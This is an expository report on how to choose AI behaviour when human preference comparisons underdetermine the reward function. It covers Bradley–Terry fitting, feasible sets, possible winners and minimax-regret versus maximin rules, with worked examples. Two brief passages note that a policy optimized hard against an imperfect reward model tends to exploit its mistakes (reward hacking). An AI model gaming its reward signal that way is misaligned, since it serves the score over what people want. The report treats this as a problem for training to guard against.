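# Robust decision rules for reward inference from incomplete human preference comparisons

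## Why a few comparisons do not settle what an AI system should do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Annotators say which of two candidate behaviours, such as two replies to the same question, is better. A program fits a reward function to their answers, which is a rule that numerically scores how good each candidate is. A second stage of training then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well on that rule. Developers use comparisons because many goals are hard to write as a formula, and because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

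Annotators see only a small share of the pairs they could compare. Many rankings and reward functions are consistent with all their answers but can differ on which behaviour is best. Voting theorists faced the same problem earlier. In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2020) asked how a group should pick a winner when its members have ranked only some of the candidates. Most of the terms below are theirs.

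RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Comparisons matter most for things a program cannot check, such as tone, style, and preferences that people struggle to put into words.

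### Collecting the comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. They could mark one clip as better, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. A typical answer took three to five seconds. For each task, a contractor judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, which took between half an hour and five hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers deliberately kept this share small because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch.

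For language models, the candidates are pieces of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of *K* replies settles *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) releases a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, and notes that annotators for preference datasets typically choose only a favourite from at most four replies. Choosing a favourite from four settles three of the six pairs and leaves the order of the other three replies unknown.

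The replies shown to annotators limit what their choices can reveal. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models, on average only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four replies with diverse values together, 60% did. If a kind of reply is missing from the comparisons, an annotator who would have preferred it cannot show that preference, however many comparisons she answers.

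### From answers to rewards

Most RLHF systems turn comparisons into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952. If option *i* has reward $r_i$ and option *j* has reward $r_j$, the chance that an annotator prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 3 raises the chance to 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, by shifting the rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

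Fitting searches for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable, by minimizing the sum of −log *P*(winner ≻ loser) over all comparisons. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first of two replies, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(73/27), just under 1. If only one annotator has answered, no finite gap is best, because a wider gap always makes that answer more probable. The fitted gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values.

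The result is a reward model: a reward function estimated from comparisons and used as a stand-in for what people want. In practice engineers take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train a policy against it. A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, by which an AI system selects its behaviour; for a language model it is the probability π(*y* | *x*) of each reply *y* to a prompt *x*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the usual objective as

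$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is included because a policy trained hard against an imperfect reward model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

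All of this yields one reward model for everybody. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every reply has a single fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows a standard logistic distribution. These assumptions treat disagreement between people as noise around a shared value. If half the annotators strongly prefer one reply and the other half strongly prefer its rival, the fitted difference in utility is zero, just as it would be for two replies that everyone found equally good.

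### How many pairs there are

A set of *m* options contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. Four options make 6 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots on 700 human answers per task, which would cover 0.14% of the pairs among a thousand clips. If the annotators' tastes differ, every pair has a separate answer for each annotator.

Not every pair needs to be compared, because some answers follow from others. Sun and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of random comparisons needed to estimate *N* scores, which grows like *N* log *N*. Reward modelling usually has far fewer comparisons than this, because each reply typically appears in only one, giving *N*/2 comparisons for *N* replies. For 10,000 replies that is 5,000 comparisons, while *N* log *N* is about 92,000 (with natural logarithms and before any constant factor).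 Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of different language models. It had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or roughly 200 for every possible pair. The Bradley–Terry model suits that setting well, but in reward modelling it has far fewer comparisons per item.

There is even less data on any single annotator. In MultiPref, a dataset of compared replies, four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept 9,846 of the pairs after filtering, or about 170 judgements per person on average. It warns that a small random sample of comparisons could leave some annotators with only one, so it sampled annotators instead and kept all the comparisons from each one selected.

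Comparisons are scarce partly because human labels are expensive. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. AI systems can supply labels much more cheaply, and Lambert reports that these perform about as well as human labels in academic work, although leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. AI labels can cover more pairs, but they record the judging system's preferences, which the human annotators may not share.

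### Numbers for pairs that nobody compared

A reward model can assign a number to any reply, including one that no annotator has seen, because it scores features of the text. Liu and colleagues give the simplest version, $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where φ is a list of features and η a list of weights. The comparisons determine the weights only to the extent that the compared replies differ in those features.

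Two reward functions can fit the same comparisons and still disagree about a new pair. Suppose the features are a reply's length, in hundreds of words, and the number of sources it cites. Annotators compare a 200-word reply that cites two sources with a 100-word reply that cites one, and 73% prefer the longer. A reward function that counts only length gives the longer reply a reward 1 higher, which fits this result. So does one that counts only sources. But for an unjudged pair, a 400-word reply with no sources and a 100-word reply with two, the first function predicts that 95% of annotators will prefer the longer reply, and the second predicts 12%. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two functions, because length and sources rose together in everything the annotators saw.

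Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that more than one reward function usually maximises the likelihood of the answers. They add that the solution becomes unique once the reward of one reference option is given. Fixing that reward settles the arbitrary zero point of the scale. It helps with unseen pairs only if a chain of comparisons links every option to the reference, or if the assumed features make up for the missing links. Data in which each reply appears only once contain hardly any such chains.

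Extrapolation still often works. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose answers were in the training data. This is decent evidence that a reward model carries over to similar people judging similar text, but little evidence of how well it judges the unusual replies a policy may produce when optimized for high scores.

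### Four replies and three annotators

An example small enough to work by hand shows how annotators' answers can leave the best choice undecided. A language model has produced four replies to one prompt, A, B, C and D, and three annotators have judged some of the pairs.

- Annotator 1 prefers A to C and A to D.
- Annotator 2 prefers B to A and A to C.
- Annotator 3 prefers C to D.

Three annotators comparing six pairs each could give 18 answers, and these are 5 of them. Annotator 2 prefers B to A and A to C, so if her preferences are transitive, she also prefers B to C, which gives a sixth answer. Transitivity gives no further answers for the other two annotators.

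An annotator's partial ranking consists of their known comparisons and everything that follows from them by transitivity. The comparisons must not form a cycle, and how well real annotators meet this condition is an empirical question. A completion is a full ranking of all the options that contradicts none of the annotator's known comparisons. In this report, "completion" always means such a ranking, not the text a language model writes. Annotator 2's partial ranking is B above A above C, so its completions differ only in where they place D.

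Comparing replies across the group requires a score. An option's Borda score, which comes from an old voting rule, is the number of options ranked below it, summed over annotators. With four replies, a first place is worth 3 points and a last place is worth 0. The score treats each step down a ranking as an equal loss, which is a substantive assumption, but it requires only the rankings. The table shows two ways to complete all three partial rankings, with the best reply first.

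| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Borda scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D | A 8, B 7, C 3, D 0 |
| Second case | A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | A 7, B 8, C 3, D 0 |

Both cases are consistent with all five answers. They differ only in whether Annotator 3 prefers A or B. Nobody asked him, and his answer decides the winner. Even D, which lost both of its comparisons, can win. If the three rankings are A > D > C > B, D > B > A > C, and C > D > B > A, then D scores 7 and no other reply scores more than 4.

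Fitting a reward model to the five answers hides this ambiguity without removing it. One such fit pools the answers, gives each reply its own Bradley–Terry reward, and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to keep the rewards finite. With λ = 0.5, B ranks first with a reward of 0.86, against 0.57 for A. With λ = 2, A ranks first with 0.30, against 0.26 for B. B's one win over A determines the order under the weak penalty, but A's three wins in four comparisons matter more under the strong one. The annotators' answers are the same in both fits, so the engineer's choice of λ determines which reply ranks first.

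More questions would help, and Annotator 3's view of A and B would be a sensible place to start. But a user is waiting, so the developer has to choose one of the four replies now, with twelve of the eighteen answers still unknown.

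## Writing down which rankings and rewards remain possible

To choose a reply while twelve of eighteen answers are missing, a developer first has to define a feasible set. This set contains every way to fill in the missing answers, or every reward function, that the developer still considers possible given the data. A rule that guards against everything in the set will be needlessly cautious if the set is so wide that it includes preferences nobody holds. But a set that is too narrow can leave out what the annotators actually want, and then a guarantee computed from it may not hold for them.

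### Keeping every completion

The least demanding form assumes only that each annotator has a full ranking in mind and answers according to it. Lu and Boutilier define the feasible set as every combination of completions, one for each annotator. In the four-reply example, Annotator 1 prefers A to C and A to D, which leaves 8 of the 24 possible rankings as completions. Annotator 2 has 4 completions and Annotator 3 has 12. One annotator's answers don't restrict another's ranking, so the numbers multiply, leaving 8 × 4 × 12 = 384 of the 13,824 possible combinations.

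A program can work with this set without listing its members. For each annotator and each option, Lu and Boutilier store which options are known to rank above it and which below. When an annotator prefers *x* to *y*, the program places *x* and everything above it over *y* and everything below it. For example, annotator 2 ranks B above A above C. If she then prefers C to D, the program places all three replies above D, which completes her ranking.

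An annotator *necessarily* prefers *x* to *y* if *x* is higher in all of her completions, and *possibly* prefers *x* if it is higher in at least one. If each option is possibly preferred to the other, her preference between them is undetermined. The stored sets contain exactly the necessary preferences, so a single look-up is enough to check this.

Some answers cannot be fully recorded as pairs. Suppose Annotator 3, who prefers C to D, adds that A is his second choice. The remaining rankings, written with the best reply first, are BACD, CABD and CADB. All three place A and C above D, but those two preferences alone allow eight rankings, so storing only pairs would lose part of his answer. Lu and Boutilier point out that answers about which item holds a given rank can be expressed as pairs only if the questions go through the ranks in order, from the top down or the bottom up.

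The set of completions can be defined without features or a model of error, but it is often very large. An annotator who has compared one pair among ten options still has 1,814,400 completions, and an option she has never compared can rank anywhere from first to last. If even one of her answers is wrong, the set excludes her true ranking; only a set that allows for wrong labels would keep it.

### Turning answers into limits on weights

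Features make the set smaller by linking one comparison to another. Write the linear reward introduced earlier as *w*·*f*(*x*), for weights *w* and features *f*(*x*). An annotator who prefers *x* to *y* then has weights that satisfy

$$w\cdot\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\ge 0.$$

Geometrically, this is a half-space, with the allowed weights on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. *Incremental Preference Elicitation in Multi-Attribute Domains for Choice and Ranking* (Benabbou, Di Sabatino Di Diodoro and colleagues, 2016) gives each annotator a separate set of weights and defines the feasible set as the overlap of that annotator's half-spaces.

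Suppose that the four replies have these features.

| Reply | Length (hundreds of words) | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 |

Annotator 1's preference for A over C gives 2*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0, where *w*₁ is the weight on length and *w*₂ the weight on sources. Her preference for A over D gives 2*w*₂ − *w*₁ ≥ 0. With *w*₁ on the horizontal axis and *w*₂ on the vertical one, the first inequality allows points on or below the line *w*₂ = 2*w*₁, and the second allows points on or above the line *w*₂ = *w*₁/2. The overlap is a wedge with its point at the origin, opening upwards and to the right. Everywhere inside it, one more source is worth between 50 and 200 extra words.

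The wedge is unbounded because doubling both weights changes no preference. Benabbou and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to 1, which reduces the wedge to a line segment from (1/3, 2/3) to (2/3, 1/3). Requiring non-negative weights is an assumption too, since it rules out an annotator who likes short replies.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) check whether a pair is still open by computing the smallest and largest difference in reward that the feasible weights allow. Each calculation is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. If the two differences have opposite signs, the pair is open, because some feasible reward functions favour one option and some favour the other. For Annotator 1, the reward of B minus that of A ranges from −1/3 to 4/3, so this pair is open. B minus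 C ranges from 2/3 to 4/3, so she must prefer B to C, although nobody asked her about B. Only four of her eight completions fit any feasible weights: BACD, BADC, ABDC and ADBC.

### What shared features save, and what they cost

Benabbou and colleagues compared the program with and without features in simulations with 30 options, five features and ten voters. They tracked minimax regret, the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can guarantee. After 20 questions per voter, regret was still above 40% of its starting value without the features and below 10% with them. After 30 questions, the program with features had identified the winner, while regret without them was still about 40%.

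The number of questions the method asked depended mostly on the number of features. With five features, it asked each voter 43.3 questions on average to find the ten best of 30 options, and 43.7 to find the ten best of 50. Sorting each voter's full list took 147 questions for 30 options and 282 for 50. With ten features and 30 options, however, the method needed 93 questions. If every option had its own feature, the benefit would disappear, because the weights could then reproduce any ranking.

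The simulated voters had preferences that were linear in the given features, so the features were right by construction, but they may be wrong for real people. Suppose Annotator 1's true ranking is ABCD, as in both cases of the earlier table. Her two answers fit that ranking, but no weights produce it. If the weights sum to 1, preferring A to B requires a length weight of at least 0.6, and preferring C to D requires one of at most 0.5. The set of remaining weights therefore excludes her real preferences even though both her answers were correct, and the developer would see no sign of the problem. If the developer later asked her about both pairs, no weights would remain. An empty set shows that something is wrong, but the cause could also be a mislabelled comparison.

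Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, warn that hand-written features can miss what users care about. In a driving task, they trained a neural network on the comparisons to add one feature to the hand-written ones, which improved predictions of people's choices. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaces the linear form with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions. He writes that, in learning from demonstrations, methods with preset features are rigid, while less structured ones need enormous amounts of data.

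Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have language models write the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and together they turn a task description into a few short programs. For pandemic rules, one feature might be the share of people in critical condition. The researchers do not assume that the features can express the true reward. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, the learned reward functions matched the true ones better than those a language model wrote directly. The preferences came from a known reward function or another language model, so the tests give little evidence about how well the features would work with human annotators.

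Correlated features cause a different problem, because they keep the feasible set wide even if they are the right features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes human values as reward components that agents share but weigh differently. In its simulated road network, the values tended to rise and fall together, which made an agent's weights hard to learn.

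### Drawing a region around a fitted reward model

Representing each answer as a half-space assumes the answer is certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a 73% chance of preferring one reply picks the other 27% of the time, so a single answer cannot rule out any weights. The alternative is to fit one reward model and keep every reward function that is close enough to it.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how close is close enough when the reward is linear in known features. Write ŵ for the fitted weights, *n* for the number of comparisons and *d* for the number of features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights *w* satisfy

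$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(w-\hat w)\cdot\big(f(x_i)-f(y_i)\big)\Big]^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where *C* is a constant. The right side is the radius, and four times as many comparisons halve it. The left side is the model's typical error in the reward difference between two compared options, so the bound limits errors only in directions that the comparisons cover. If every compared pair differed by one source for each hundred words, adding 5 to one weight and subtracting 5 from the other would leave the left side unchanged. The region would be an endless strip. Zhu and colleagues close it by assuming a maximum size for the weights, and in directions without data the width of the region comes entirely from that assumption.

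They also give a reason to keep the region. They construct cases in which a policy chosen using only the fitted weights falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons are available. In the same cases, a policy chosen by scoring options cautiously within the region approaches the best one as data accumulate, provided the comparisons cover the relevant options well enough.

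Proven radii can be too large to be useful. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives an error bound for rewards between 0 and 1 that need not be linear. It bounds the summed squared error over the compared pairs by 2*e* log(*N*/δ), where *N* measures the number of candidate reward functions. The published proof omits a square, and the constant should be 4*e*², or about 30. With the corrected constant, 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is at most 0.17. With 100 comparisons the limit is 1.7, which rules out very little because two reward differences on this scale are at most 2 apart.

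For large neural reward models, engineers usually estimate the region instead. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) explains that an ordinary reward model outputs one score with no indication of its uncertainty, and describes two remedies. Engineers can train several reward models and measure the spread of their scores, or replace a model's last layer with one that outputs a probability distribution. A separate parameter then serves as the radius, setting how far the worst case may depart from the estimated distribution.

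The uncertainty estimate can easily be too narrow. With five reward models, the measured variance has a relative error of about 71%. If all five learned the same mistake, their scores agree even though they are wrong. Hahami and colleagues add that training on wins and losses alone removes the difference between a 51% preference and a 99% one, which makes the stated uncertainty less reliable.

A developer can calculate how large an error would reverse each judgement, instead of choosing a radius in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does this for a reply's advantage, which is how much better the reply scores than the average reply. Dividing the size of the advantage by its sensitivity to the reward model's parameters gives roughly how far the parameters must move to flip its sign. For an advantage of 1, that distance is about 0.5 if the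 sensitivity is 2, but only 0.05 if it is 20. Varying only the last layer takes less computation, but it can make a judgement look more robust than it is, because the resulting radius is never smaller than the one for all parameters. Regions can also be based on the number of comparisons behind each pair, or on a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

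### Choosing a scale for the gaps

Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made, under one given completion or reward function. It depends on the sizes of the gaps between options, which the order does not determine. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9, choosing B gives a regret of 0.1. If B is worth 0.1, the regret is 0.9, although the order is the same. Without a fixed scale, regret has no upper limit, because the rewards can be multiplied by any positive number and still fit the same answers.

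The Borda score avoids this by making every step in a ranking worth one point. Reward functions leave more freedom in choosing the scale. We can fix the range, so that each annotator's worst option gets 0 and best gets 1, or fix the sum, so that each annotator has the same total to spread over the options.

Fixing the range of each annotator's scores can select a different winner than fixing their sum. Suppose two annotators like A, B and C equally and dislike D, while a third annotator likes only D. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, A scores 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and D scores 1, so A wins. With a fixed sum of 1, the first two annotators each give A only 1/3, so A scores 2/3 and D wins with 1. The fixed range gives every annotator the same distance between best and worst, while the fixed sum gives more influence to annotators who care about a single option. The comparisons don't show which is fairer.

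With linear rewards, developers often fix the scale of the weights instead. Benabbou and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit the sum of their absolute values, and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) sets the Euclidean length of the weight vector to 1, which also permits negative weights. The units of the features then affect regret. For Annotator 1, B can beat A by at most 4/3 and A can beat B by at most 1/3, a ratio of four to one. If the table listed length in words instead of hundreds of words, the same preferences would remain possible, but the ratio would be about two to one with weights that sum to 1.

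### Trading a gain on one prompt against a loss on another

A policy has to answer many prompts, and fixing a separate reward range for each treats them all as equally important. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot correct this. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always select the model a developer most prefers.

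The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better reply to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better reply to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers Model 2. They agree about which reply is better on each prompt, so they would answer every comparison identically. A training method would receive the same data from both developers, however many of these comparisons they answered, so it would select the same model for both and be wrong for one of them.

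Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and a rival that improves the style of two other replies, worth 0.2 units each. The rival wins on two of the three prompts, but its total gain is only 0.4 units. Comparing such totals requires a reward function that uses the same unit for every prompt. Each prompt can still have its own zero point, because a constant added to the reward of every reply to a prompt cancels when two models are compared on that prompt.

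The result matters only when each model is better on some prompts, but this seems to be common. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. On 27% of the examples, the model fit the preferences worse after training than before.

The theorem also applies only to comparisons between replies to the same prompt. Asking a developer whether the medical correction matters more than the two improvements in style would settle that case, and this is still an ordinary comparison. Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis extends to comparisons between replies to different prompts.

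Models with shared features avoid the theorem by assuming that the same weights apply to every prompt. Under this assumption, Annotator 1's answers about one prompt imply that a source is worth between 50 and 200 words on every prompt. But a source may matter far more in a medical answer than in a joke, and two features that measure only length and sources cannot represent this difference.

The Bradley–Terry model also infers the gaps between rewards from how often people agree. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, but the second improvement matters much more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to measure how often people agree.

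They propose collecting cardinal feedback, numbers that show how much better one reply is than another. They asked five annotators for the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one, and gathered over 25,000 judgements. Naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than giving a plain preference.

In one experiment, annotators also chose between two policies that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the policy they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but the researchers chose this design because it had looked promising in a pilot, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. The payments were hypothetical, and the annotators agreed with one another only about 67% of the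 time on a small shared set.

Less demanding methods can also provide information about the gaps. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded answers to learn the reward difference between one grade and the next. Its predictions on new data were within one grade about 85% of the time. *ResponseRank* infers preference strength from response times, and in its tests this recovered utility differences better than the Bradley–Terry model did.

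Measuring preferences in money does not solve the problem of comparing people. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This is harmless when only one person's preferences count, but when several annotators' values are added together, it affects how much weight each person gets, as does scaling each person's values to a fixed range or a fixed sum.

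## Choosing a worst-case criterion

A developer who has a feasible set of reward functions and a scale still needs a rule for choosing an option. Usually no option is best under every reward function in the set, and then reasonable rules pick different options.

### Possible and necessary winners

A *possible winner* is an option with the highest score in at least one combination of completions. A *necessary winner* has the highest score in all of them. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits Konczak and Lang with introducing the problem of finding both.

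In the running example, all four replies are possible winners. A, B and D each win in at least one of the completions given earlier, and C wins with 6 points if the three rankings are A > C > D > B, B > A > C > D and C > D > B > A. No reply is a necessary winner, because A loses in one of the two cases tabulated earlier and B, C and D lose in the other. The two concepts therefore don't eliminate any reply.

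*Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) notes that a necessary winner may not exist. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) notes that finding all the possible winners is NP-hard for most common voting rules, so no known method is fast on every large case. Lu and Boutilier call necessary and possible winners "purely epistemic notions" because they describe what the data imply about the winner but don't give a way to choose one.

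Restricting the choice to possible winners can even exclude the safest option. In an earlier paper, *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011), Lu and Boutilier show this with a rule that gives an option one point for each annotator who ranks it in the top two. In a version with five annotators, one has X and Y in the top two, and another has Y and Z. Each of the other three leaves out Y and includes X, Z or both, but nobody knows which. Y therefore scores 2, and X and Z score at least 5 between them, so one of them always beats Y. But Y can fall at most 2 points short of the winner, while X or Z can fall 3 short. Lu and Boutilier accept choosing an option that cannot win if its largest possible shortfall is smaller than the others'.

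### Four criteria

Suppose that only two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, fit the data, and that a developer must choose between two options, *a* and *b*.

| Option | Value under $r_1$ | Value under $r_2$ | Lowest value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *b* | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Write *R* for the feasible set and *r*(*x*) for the value of option *x* under reward function *r*. Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950, selects the option with the highest guaranteed value:

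$$\max_x\;\min_{r\in R}\; r(x).$$

It selects *b*, which is worth at least 2, whereas *a* may be worth nothing.

Leonard Savage, also a statistician, presented minimax regret in 1951; Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit Niehans with it as well. It compares each option with the best one available under the same reward function:

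$$\min_x\;\max_{r\in R}\;\Big[\max_y r(y)-r(x)\Big].$$

Minimax regret selects *a* because its maximum regret is 4, under $r_2$, while that of *b* is 6, under $r_1$. The smallest maximum regret is zero exactly when some option is a necessary winner, counting ties for first place as wins.

Expected value requires a prior, which is a probability π(*r*) for each reward function, and selects the option with the highest average:

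$$\max_x\;\sum_{r\in R}\pi(r)\,r(x).$$

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces this idea back to the 1700s. If $r_1$ has probability *p*, then *a* is worth 8*p* on average and *b* is worth 4 − 2*p*, so *a* is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.4.

A developer who cannot commit to one prior may still be willing to say that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She can then guard against the worst prior in a set *P*, using either values or regrets:

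$$\max_x\,\min_{\pi\in P}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_x\,\max_{\pi\in P}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_y r(y)-r(x)\Big].$$

Economists call the criterion maxmin expected utility when it uses values and minimax expected regret when it uses regrets. For the range 0.3 to 0.7, maxmin expected utility selects *b*, whose lowest average value is 2.6, against 2.4 for *a*. Minimax expected regret selects *a*, whose highest average regret is 2.8, against 4.2 for *b*. If she narrows the range to 0.4–0.6, both criteria select *a*. The width of the set of priors determines how cautious the choice is. As Halpern and Leung explain, a set with one prior gives the same choices as expected value, and the set of all priors gives the same choices as plain minimax regret.

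### Why measure regret instead of value

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) considers a planner who faces one scenario in which every option does badly. Under maximin, the planner chooses by that scenario alone, even if the options hardly differ there and differ greatly in every other scenario. Minimax regret gives weight to the scenarios in which the choice makes a difference.

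They also tested both rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimizing the worst regret led to 0.329. A planner who knew the probabilities could have reached 0.325, only 0.004 lower than the regret rule. But equally likely scenarios favour a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

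Another reason to use regret is that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. For example, $r_2$ fits the answers equally well if 10 is added to all its values. This raises the lowest value of *a* to 8 and leaves that of *b* at 2, so maximin switches to *a*. The regrets don't change, because the 10 cancels in the subtraction. A developer who applies maximin to fitted rewards needs a defensible zero point, such as the score of a human-written answer.

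### When an unchosen option changes the choice

Now add an option *c*, worth 0 under $r_1$ and 10 under $r_2$.

| Option | Values | Regret under $r_1$ | Regret under $r_2$ | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (8, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| *b* | (2, 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| *c* | (0, 10) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With *c* added, minimax regret selects *b* instead of *a*, although neither of those options has changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. Anderson and Zachary note that theorists have recognized this weakness since Savage's original paper.

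Although *b* wins when all three options are available, it loses to each of the others when we compare them two at a time. It loses to *a*, and it loses to *c* with a max regret of 6 against 2. With three reward functions, pairwise choices can form a cycle. For example, if the options are worth (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), pairwise comparisons give the first a smaller max regret than the second, the second a smaller one than the third, and the third a smaller one than the first.

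*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no fixed ranking of options can represent regret minimization. Theorists have to use a choice function instead, which lists the options selected from each available set. A fixed ranking can represent maxmin expected utility, because the score it gives an option doesn't depend on the other options available.

Anderson and Zachary worry most about manipulation, since a firm could submit an extra project just to change which of the others wins. The problem is milder for a developer choosing among sampled replies, but drawing one more sample can still reverse the choice between two earlier ones.

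A defender of minimax regret can answer that *c* is relevant even if nobody chooses it, because it shows that a value of 10 was attainable under $r_2$. Choosing *a* could therefore forgo much more than the original table suggested. The economist Jörg Stoye replaced the violated requirement with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Under this axiom, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, under every reward function, some old option is at least as good. For example, adding an option worth (1, 3) to the original table leaves *a* as the choice.

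Manipulating minimax regret by adding an option requires one that is strictly best under some feasible reward function. This requirement gives decent protection if the set of feasible reward functions is narrow, but if the set is wide, a single far-fetched reward function may be enough to meet it.

### When a change of units changes the choice

Halving $r_1$ in the example of *a* and *b* changes the values to (4, 0) for *a* and (1, 4) for *b*. Choosing *a* still risks a regret of 4, but choosing *b* now risks only 3, so minimax regret selects *b*, even though both reward functions rank the options as before.

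The other criteria have the same weakness. Between options worth (4, 3) and (2, 8), maximin selects the first. If $r_1$ doubles, the options are worth (8, 3) and (4, 8), and maximin selects the second. Under expected value with equal probabilities, halving $r_1$ in the original table changes the averages from 4 and 3 to 2 and 2.5, which again moves the choice from *a* to *b*. This has the same effect as giving $r_1$ half as much weight in the prior, so choosing an arbitrary scale is equivalent to choosing an arbitrary prior.

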